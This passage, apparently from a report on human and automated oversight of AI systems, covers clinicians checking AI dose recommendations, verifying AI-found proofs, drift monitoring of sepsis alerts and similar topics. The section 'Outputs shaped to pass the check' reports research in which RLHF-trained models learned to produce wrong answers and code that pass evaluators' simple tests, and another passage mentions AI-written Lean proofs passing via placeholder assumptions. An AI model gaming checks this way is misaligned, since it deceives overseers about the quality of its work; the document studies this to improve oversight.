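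Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It differs from the loss of attention that comes with a long, uneventful watch, because these radiologists were busy and alert. They were looking for small bright lumps, and the gorilla was large and dark. Expertise did not prevent the error, though it may have helped a little. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that four of the radiologists saw the gorilla, while none of the novices in the same study did.

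A gorilla has no medical meaning, and the researchers had asked for lumps, so the result doesn't show that radiologists can recognise only one unusual thing in six. In ordinary work, radiologists are expected to report important findings unrelated to the reason for the scan. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that they don't usually find these by chance, because they have learned what such findings look like and may follow a set search routine.

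Inattentional blindness also occurs with findings that would matter to a patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of it in radiology, some of which used such findings, including a large breast mass.

Asking people to look for danger in general may not be enough either. In an experiment in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive there. One photograph contained an unexpected pedestrian. Only 10% of participants failed to report a child running towards the road, but more than half failed to report an adult or child standing beside it. The brief exposure makes the test harder than most review work, although a reviewer with a long queue may not spend much longer on each case.

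Automatic detectors have a similar weakness, as the tests with ink marks on skin photographs showed. But a detector applies the same calculation to every input, whatever else is in the queue, so checking for one kind of oddity does not make it miss another that it could otherwise catch.

### When each has the advantage

People are most likely to do better than detectors when the oddity is something they know from general experience or training, and when looking for it is part of their job. A radiologist who checks each scan for the wrong organ, a surgical implant or a tumour outside the model's list has a good chance of finding one, even if the model is better at classifying the tumours on the list. People also have the advantage when the evidence isn't in the input, as with Meehl's broken leg.

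Detectors do better than people when people cannot perceive or interpret the difference, as with DNA, or when the difference looks too ordinary to notice, as changes in equipment often do. In the medical-image tests described earlier, the best detector responded strongly to differences between scanners and institutions, which a radiologist might ignore because they don't affect the diagnosis. Detectors are also better for checking large numbers of inputs, provided that someone can deal with the false alarms.

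Both people and detectors will miss some unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an illness changes a patient's heart sounds in a way that physicians take for normal and that the network has no feature to represent. The detector's score stays low, and the system labels the recording "normal" with high confidence. Listening more carefully or lowering the detector's threshold is unlikely to help. The clinic will probably learn of the problem only when it compares the system's labels with what later happened to the patients.

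## Judging whether an output is plausible when the reviewer could not have produced it

A reviewer can examine the output even when the input looks normal. They need no skill at the task to spot some faults, such as a heart rate of 600. How many other faults they can catch depends on what they can compare the output with.

### Five checks on a drug dose

Suppose an AI system recommends treatment for patients whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low because of an infection. One patient weighs 70 kg and is receiving noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The system recommends 0.20 for the next hour. Each millilitre in the syringe contains 80 micrograms, so the pump has to run at

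*0.20 × 70 × 60 ÷ 80 = 10.5 millilitres an hour*.

In this invented example, a junior doctor reviews a recommended dose that they could not have chosen themselves. The doctor can still compare it with the hospital's limit of 1.0, which no valid dose can exceed. They can check that the pump rate matches the dose, weight and syringe strength on the screen. They can also make a rough estimate before seeing the recommendation. The patient's blood pressure is only a little below target, which suggests a dose between 0.15 and 0.25.

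Two more checks take longer. The doctor can test the system on a case with a known answer, such as a practice patient whose pump rate the pharmacy has already worked out. The doctor can also ask for evidence that is easy to verify, such as the blood-pressure readings behind the recommendation, and compare it with the patient's chart. The table shows six faults and the check that exposes each one.

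| What has gone wrong | Dose shown | Pump rate shown | What exposes it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Lost decimal point | 20 | 1,050 | The limit of 1.0 |
| Weight in pounds used as kilograms | 0.20 | 23.1 | The other figures give 10.5 |
| Another patient's test results | 0.60 | 31.5 | The estimate of 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Ward now uses syringes of twice the strength | 0.20 | 10.5 | The practice case, which should give 5.25 |
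| Blood pressure of 62 read as 52 | 0.25 | 13.1 | The chart |
| Internal bleeding missed | 0.20 | 10.5 | None of the five |

The last patient is bleeding and needs blood more than noradrenaline. The recommended dose is within the limit, the arithmetic is right, the increase is about what the doctor expected, the practice case works, and the readings match the chart. To catch the mistake, the doctor would have to recognise signs of bleeding in those readings, which takes expertise they lack. A smaller mistake, such as recommending 0.20 when 0.17 would have been better, would also pass. Passing all five checks rules out many clerical and technical faults but is weak evidence that the medical judgment is right.

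### Rejecting a good answer because it is surprising

*Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which intensive-care doctors made similar judgments. Each of 38 doctors treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, paper charts and a monitor. For each patient, they prescribed fluid and noradrenaline, saw doses that they believed an AI system had recommended, and said whether they would stop a machine from giving those doses automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Four of the six were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

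The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those on which they asked for another doctor's opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Those rates imply about 63 correct stops and 44 mistaken ones, so roughly three stops in five were right. A third of the recommendations in the study were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, doctors stopping recommendations at the same rates would be right in about one stop in 36.

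The 83% is a catch rate for gross faults, because the researchers designed the unsafe doses to look wrong to most clinicians. The 29% is harder to interpret because nobody knows the best dose for such patients, and the doctors' own prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. Some of these stops may therefore have been reasonable. Eye-tracking, which worked for half the doctors, showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when the dose was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They seem to have noticed that a dose was odd without investigating why.

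Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that is better than doctors on average will sometimes recommend something they would not have done. If it gives no reason, they can't tell whether the recommendation is better than their own choice or a mistake.

A short calculation shows why surprise becomes a worse guide as the system improves. Suppose the junior doctor's estimates of the right dose miss by a standard deviation of 0.10 and the system's by 0.03, and that the two errors are independent and follow bell curves. With nothing else to go on, the share of any disagreement that is likely to be the system's error is

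*0.03² ÷ (0.03² + 0.10²) = 8%*.

If the system recommends 0.20 more than the doctor expected, the best guess is that the doctor's estimate was about 0.18 too low and the recommendation less than 0.02 too high. A doctor who rejects every recommendation that differs this much from their estimate will mostly reject recommendations that would have corrected that estimate.

A rough estimate is much better at catching lost decimal points and mixed-up records, which do not follow the bell curve. Ordinary errors would produce a disagreement of more than 0.30 in about four cases in a thousand. If faults that large occur in one case in a thousand, about one in five such disagreements is a real fault. That is frequent enough to justify opening the chart or calling a senior colleague, but not replacing the system's dose with the doctor's own.

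### When checking is easier than producing

A surprising answer is much less of a problem when anyone can verify the evidence for it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebraic geometry. He found it with the language model Claude Fable 5 and announced it in a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

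The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output. The counterexample is a map on three numbers that has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same point.

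Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why nobody was likely to find it by brute force. For a typical map of this size to have a constant determinant, 1,299 equations would have to hold, with only 120 adjustable numbers to satisfy them. Checking the answer is quick by comparison. The third number in the map's output is

*2x − 3x²y − x³z*.

This output number is plainly zero at the point (0, 0, −1/4). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and at (−1, 3/2, 13/2) it is −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. The other two output numbers and the determinant take a little longer to check but need no more insight. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle, and they note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

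Without this evidence, a reviewer who went by plausibility could easily have rejected the result. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days later, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and asked for a source, though a page of arithmetic would have settled whether the counterexample was valid.

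Checking is easy here because the output includes a map and three points, and their properties decide the question. A forecast includes nothing comparable. If a system gives a patient a 30% chance of dying within a year, a reviewer can check that the chance it gives of dying within a month is not higher, and that the figure isn't wildly different from the rate for similar patients. These checks can't establish that 30% is correct, and neither can the outcome, since both death and survival are compatible with a 30% chance. Only the results of many forecasts can show whether about 30% of patients given that figure die within a year.

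Long arguments are hard to check for a different reason. A reviewer can check a counterexample with a few calculations, but a proof with 200 steps can fail at any of them. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that verifying a research paper in mathematics may not be much easier than writing it. Readers usually save effort by trusting that a human author believed every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in the paper, is less inclined to read an AI-written proof closely because it comes from something that "believed that what they are writing is plausible".

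A developer can sometimes make a long argument easier to check by having the system write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer verifies every step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that such a proof can't be wrong unless the checker is, provided it uses no unproved assumptions. In one audit of 44 AI-written proofs that Lean had accepted, 19 were rejected because they contained a placeholder telling Lean to assume the result. A program can search for placeholders, but Lean cannot check whether the statement it verified is the one people wanted. Another audit found formal statements that were true only because their conditions could never be met, just as "every patient over 200 years old recovers" is true because no such patient exists.

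The reviewer then reads the statement instead of the proof. This is far less work, but it requires someone who can tell when a short formal statement is wrong.

### Whether people choose the right test

Programmers are not very good at judging whether assertions written by a language model are correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets a condition and raises an error if it doesn't. Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues (2026) tested 86 programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Each programmer saw ten short programs, each with a model-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was right. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both judgments.

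In one of the researchers' examples, a program reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion looks reasonable, but it skips pairs of equal numbers. If a list contains 5 twice, the program correctly answers yes, and the assertion wrongly raises an error. A reviewer who tried such a list would find the mistake without following the logic.

Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations made people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation. The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the experiment measured how well people read them, and a better model would not necessarily change that.

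*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two ways a check can fail. The check may pass a false claim even when the person does it properly, or the person may do it incorrectly. Both happened in an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people used an AI coding agent to write short programs. Some of the agent's programs contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, and participants knew these checks covered only basic functions.

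In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. The example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. This is the known-case check from the dose example, and a reviewer can do it without knowing how the program works.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. They did some checking of their own in 65 cases, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its work. In 40 cases they tested something relevant to the requirements. The result exposed the defect in 35 of these, and participants recognised it in 30. They therefore left defects unfixed mostly because they chose the wrong test, and much less often because they misread the result of a good one.

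Participants' confidence did not show whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that this kind of approval can make an unvalidated result look as if a human had verified it.

Choosing a good test also takes some of the skill that the reviewer may lack. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate would probably differ with other defects.

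Experts in another field did little better with planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) asked education experts to verify an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. By the break-even rule, overriding the system at those rates would improve accuracy only if more than about 18% of its ratings were wrong. The experts often recognised a problem but did not change their own rating.

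### Outputs shaped to pass the check

Training can favour errors that are hard to notice, whereas planted errors aren't selected for this. Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare or rate answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and training rewards the model for answers that this program scores highly. A model can therefore earn reward for a wrong answer if it looks right.

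Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training). They gave 35 people three minutes each to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. The models were small and dated from 2023. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because they had found that their evaluators relied on simple tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs from the models before and after training.

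| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, program trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, program trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. Before training, an incorrect program usually failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, and their code was harder to read. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't being lazy.

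However, the training was flawed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned rewards did not receive the passage. The model learned to be persuasive because it had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When they used a newer model and restored the full passages in one of the question settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

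The critics did not repeat the human tests or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Their critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training misleads people this much. It doesn't change the findings that people accepted more wrong outputs from these models, and that a model rewarded for passing simple tests could write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests and were still wrong. A reviewer's checks are less useful if the developer has trained the system on similar ones, so a reviewer should keep some test cases that the developer has not used.

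### Predicting where a model will fail

Reviewers can't check everything, so they have to decide which outputs deserve a closer look. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people do this, across 79 tasks. Participants saw what a language model had got right or wrong and predicted where else it would succeed. Their predictions followed consistent patterns, but the models' performance did not fit those patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people who saw a model succeed on one question trusted it on others that it got wrong.

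Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that a task's difficulty for people is a useful but unsafe guide to whether a language model will fail at it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, they tested models released between 2020 and 2023 on five kinds of task. Errors became more common as tasks became harder for people, but the models also failed at easy ones, so there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking. Earlier models often failed to give a usable answer, while later ones usually gave a plausible answer, which was sometimes wrong.

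Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, whether the models' answers were correct. People knew which questions were hard but did not reject more answers to them. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks where they rarely accepted wrong answers. Anagrams clearly show that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Few people can quickly unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can confirm "acknowledgements" by crossing off the letters.

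The error rates in both studies are out of date because current models are far more capable. But better models make reviewers' task harder in one respect, since the remaining errors are rarer and less likely to be on questions that look difficult.

### Help from arguments and critiques

Another AI system might help reviewers find flaws that they can't find themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple forms of help in *Confirmation bias*. In one study, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise after talking to GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time on these questions. The participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

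In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The guidance did not help overall, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably done well because they had knowledge the model lacked; this advantage shrinks as models improve.

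Debate puts a wrong answer under more scrutiny because a second AI system argues against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, read arguments by the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers gave about half of the people a mistaken view of the topic beforehand. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. It did not improve when a single copy argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one.

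Debate clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, but groups using weighted votes after the debate scored 65.3%, when guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time on the same topics before reading any debate. The comparison is loose because many of the human judges began with a mistaken view, but it suggests that people can benefit from a debate and still be less accurate than the model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which debate worked best of four forms of oversight, although all four worked less well as the system under review grew stronger.

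A critique gives the reviewer a narrower job than a debate. The reviewer can examine one step that the critic says is wrong, which is often much easier than deciding whether a 50-page proof is right. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which the company's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined the reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. It found no major error remaining in a main result, but some reviews were much less thorough than others.

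A critic's failure to find an error is weaker evidence than an error it does find. In another case in the *Notes*, OSVerify found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted and another AI system had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. Repeated approval from similar critics may only mean that they miss the same errors.

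Different critics find different errors. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak did not count false alarms. A reviewer who can't judge the critics' objections might reject a sound paper because of an objection that only seems serious, and pooling several critics would probably produce more of these.

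In all seven of the errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Human experience may help reviewers notice such omissions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers. One of them found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought the human reviews made points that "can only come from years of experience". A reviewer can also learn what a complete report should contain, or read it from a checklist, without being able to do the research.

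## Noticing that circumstances have changed

Dataset shift, such as the one new stethoscopes caused in the heart-sound example, can make a system less accurate even though every input looks familiar and every output looks plausible.

Suppose that, in a normal month, a hospital admits 100 patients with a high fever and a fast pulse, and 30 of them develop bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A program trained on such patients estimates each one's risk at 30%. A viral epidemic then brings in another 200 patients with the same fever and pulse, of whom ten develop bacterial sepsis. The true rate is now 40 in 300, or 13%, but the program still estimates 30% for every patient.

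Neither a doctor nor a detector that checks inputs one at a time flags any of the new patients as unusual, because the training data contained plenty of people like them. The mistake can be found only by comparing many patients' scores with their outcomes.

### Technology, population and behaviour

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, sort the common causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. In one of their technological examples, a program predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. According to their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital switched record-keeping software, because the new software stored the same measurements slightly differently.

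Moving a program to another hospital can change the mix of patients. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a chest X-ray program installed in a provincial hospital in Vietnam. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, was 0.831 in development and 0.653 in the hospital. Only 28% of the hospital's X-rays were abnormal, against 48% in the training data, and a lower share of abnormal X-rays lowers the F1 score by itself. If 48% had been abnormal, the program's catch rate and false-alarm rate in the hospital would have given a score of about 0.74. Roughly half of the fall therefore came from the mix of patients, and the program did not necessarily get as much worse at reading X-rays as the score suggests.

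A change in people's behaviour can alter medical records even when patients' health stays the same. When the agency that runs the US government's health insurance programmes introduced new codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the recorded death rate among patients with sepsis fell. A program that had learned the earlier death rate would then have overestimated these patients' risk of dying.

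### The sepsis alert at Michigan

Finlayson and colleagues' main example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn staff about sepsis. It estimates each patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and the University of Michigan's hospital set it to alert staff at a score of 6. It was not very reliable even before the pandemic. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one.

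In spring 2020 the hospital began to fill with COVID-19 patients. Many had a fever from the virus, so fever was a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis than when the developers built the model. Nurses were the first to notice the consequences. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalls in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that they reported a volume of alerts that "felt untenable". The committee switched the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

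People on the wards caught this problem by noticing how many alerts there were, which is easier than noticing that more of them are wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, are more cautious, because they counted alerts without checking whether they were correct. Between a week shortly before the first COVID-19 cases and a week shortly after, alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

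The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% and left the number of alerts unchanged. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or from changes in the existing ones.

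Some of the extra alerts were probably right. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found that 28% of COVID-19 admissions at five Massachusetts hospitals involved sepsis associated with the virus itself. Even a correct alert may have been little use, though, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacteria. Indirect evidence also suggests that the model became less accurate. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis or several other illnesses.

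Switching the alerts off was reasonable whichever explanation is right, because nurses could not respond to so many.

### A drift test on the same alerts

Automatic drift monitoring compares recent cases with earlier ones and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than ordinary variation would explain. One of the simplest methods is the control chart, which comes from factory quality control. An analyst takes a weekly figure, calculates its average and standard deviation over a normal period, and sets a limit three standard deviations above the average.

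Wong and colleagues' weekly counts show roughly how such a chart would have performed. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. The limit is therefore

*9.03 + 3 × 0.43 = 10.3%*.

Alerts averaged 921 a day with a standard deviation of 42, which gives a limit of 1,047. The table shows the next four weeks.

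| Days since first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7–13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14–20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21–27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |

The share passes its limit in the second week, well before Michigan switched the alerts off. It rose that week only because the hospitals had fewer patients, and the number of alerts was slightly lower than usual. The number of alerts doesn't pass its limit until the fourth week, about when the nurses' complaints led to the shutdown. A chart for a single hospital would have been noisier and perhaps slower. Neither chart could have shown the cause, but everyone in the hospital already knew it.

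Another common statistic is the population stability index. The analyst sorts cases into groups, multiplies the change in each group's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and adds up the results. With two groups, patients with and without an alert, a rise from 9.4% to 20.5% gives

*(0.205 − 0.094) × ln(0.205/0.094) + (0.795 − 0.906) × ln(0.795/0.906) = 0.10*.

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (2026) gives 0.25 as an example of an alarm threshold. An organisation that used this threshold would have missed a doubling of the alert rate. Sorting the risk scores into more groups might have pushed the index over the threshold, so whether the alarm is triggered depends partly on choices the analyst makes in advance.

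### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

Monitoring the system's errors directly would be better, but the true outcomes often arrive too late. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) needed 39 months of follow-up to find which cancers an AI system had missed on mammograms. Most drift tests therefore use the system's inputs, internal features or outputs, which are available immediately.

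A change in any of these does not necessarily make the system less accurate. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing any output. A drift test on the features raised an alarm all six times, and a test on the outputs never did. The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or brightening them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of these trials and the output test in 52%.

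Changes in the classifiers' outputs reliably predicted how much less accurate their probabilities became. Changes in the features did not, even though the test on the features raised more alarms. However, the features seemed to be the better guide to how well the classifiers still ranked ill patients above healthy ones. An organisation therefore has to decide which kind of deterioration it cares about before it chooses a test.

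Drift tests can also miss a harmful change altogether. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) gives the example of a program trained, before there was a vaccine, to predict COVID-19 deaths. Once vaccination became widespread, it would greatly overestimate the risk to patients. If later patients' scans looked like earlier ones and the program had no record of who was vaccinated, its inputs and outputs would both look normal, and the problem would show up only in the death records.

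### How much one reviewer can see

Even a reviewer who checks cases all day sees too few of them to notice a rise in errors. Suppose the system's error rate rises from 2% to 3%. The reviewer handles 400 cases a month and, unrealistically, recognises every error. They would see about eight errors in a normal month and 12 after the change. But normal months vary, and about one in nine has 12 errors or more.

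A reviewer who raises the alarm at 14 errors in a month will raise a false one in about 3% of normal months and will notice the change in slightly under a third of the months that follow it. To have a 90% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the reviewer needs about 2,000 cases, or five months' work. A reviewer who recognises only half the errors needs about 4,000 cases, which ten reviewers could reach in a month by pooling their counts.

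People who work with medical AI describe the same difficulty. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 of them, including clinicians and computer scientists. One interviewee imagined several nurses who each see a tool fail for the same kind of patient, months apart, and each assume it was a one-off. Most interviewees could describe real failures, but nearly all had been found by chance or through ad hoc checks. In one hospital, a laboratory computer system (not necessarily AI) produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

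Automatic tests did not solve the problem for the interviewees. One team calculates drift regularly and finds that the predictions always drift, partly because of weekly and seasonal patterns, so somebody still has to decide which changes matter. The study was small and the interviewees chose which stories to tell, but *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) also reports that monitoring of radiology AI often depends on informal feedback from users and occasional audits.

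### What people know in advance

People's main advantage over drift tests is that they can hear about a change before it affects any cases. A radiographer knows when a new scanner is coming, and a manager knows when a new policy takes effect. A test can detect the change only after enough cases have arrived to show a difference. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report changes in equipment, record-keeping and practice, and ask a committee to check whether the system still works.

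Kelly and colleagues' study suggests how useful such a warning could be. They ran Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 London screening sites, without affecting patients' care. They had used data from 2016 to set its threshold for recalling women for further tests. In the first two weeks or so, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers noticed the gap when they reviewed the recall rates, and adjusted the threshold.

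A newer scanner may have contributed to the extra recalls. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its older one. Anyone who knew this, and knew which sites had bought the newer model, could have predicted extra recalls before the first scan. The AI was as good as before at ranking women with cancer above women without it, so a new threshold was a sensible remedy.

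This gap was easy to find because it was large and because people were reading the same mammograms. Kelly and colleagues warn that results varied widely from week to week, which would hide a smaller drift. A service that stops using human readers also loses the comparison. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists could keep reading a random sample of the X-rays that the AI passed as normal.

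People can know about a change without knowing whether it matters, though. Finlayson and colleagues list a more sensitive troponin test, used to help diagnose heart attacks, as a likely cause of dataset shift. Two Toronto hospitals adopted it in February 2015. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) later used records from seven of the city's hospitals to simulate monitoring a program that predicts deaths. They compared the program's outputs for different groups of patients and found no shift when the troponin test changed.

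They did find shifts at another hospital when doctors began ordering fewer of two other blood tests. For patients with respiratory disease, the program's AUROC fell by 12 percentage points. Ordering fewer tests doesn't involve installing anything new, so a reviewer might well have had no warning of the more harmful change.

The same study shows that a test can easily miss even an event as well known as the pandemic. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. They found a shift in the April 2020 data only when they looked at 14 days at a time.

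### The record in sales forecasting

Sales forecasting provides a much larger test of whether people use advance knowledge well. Software predicts demand for each product from past sales, and planners adjust the forecast for things not reflected in those sales, such as a price cut next month. A planned promotion resembles Meehl's broken leg because it is easy to verify and missing from the formula, but its effect on sales is much less certain than the effect of a broken leg on a trip to the cinema.

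*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them, reducing average error by 3.6 percentage points according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). At the fourth, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. That comparison is unfair to the retailer's planners, who were often estimating the stock needed to prevent a shortage instead of the most likely sales.

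Large adjustments usually helped, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think that planners make a large change only when they have reliable information, because a big mistake would attract their managers' attention. Many of the small changes looked like tweaks by people who wanted to show they were doing their job.

Downward adjustments were also much more useful than upward ones. At the three companies, more than a third of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. A planner might raise a forecast from 600 units to 650 and then see sales of 580. Banning only upward adjustments would have increased the gain from 3.6 points to over 20. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They don't recommend a ban, since some promotions do increase sales.

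*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, and its results are less favourable to the planners. Their adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or not very informative cues. A statistical correction for the planners' biases made the adjusted forecasts more accurate.

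So people who are in a position to know about a coming change don't reliably turn that knowledge into better predictions. The large downward adjustments suggest that they sometimes do, and records of their reasons for adjusting would help show when. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to keep such records, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

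Sales planners have a harder job than a reviewer who only reports changes, because they have to guess the direction and size of a change's effect, and their guess replaces the forecast. A radiographer who reports a new scanner doesn't have to predict how it will affect the AI's readings. Someone can find out by running the AI on a batch of images from the scanner. If the report is a false alarm, the test has taken a few hours and changed no patient's diagnosis.

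## Dividing the spotting between detector and person

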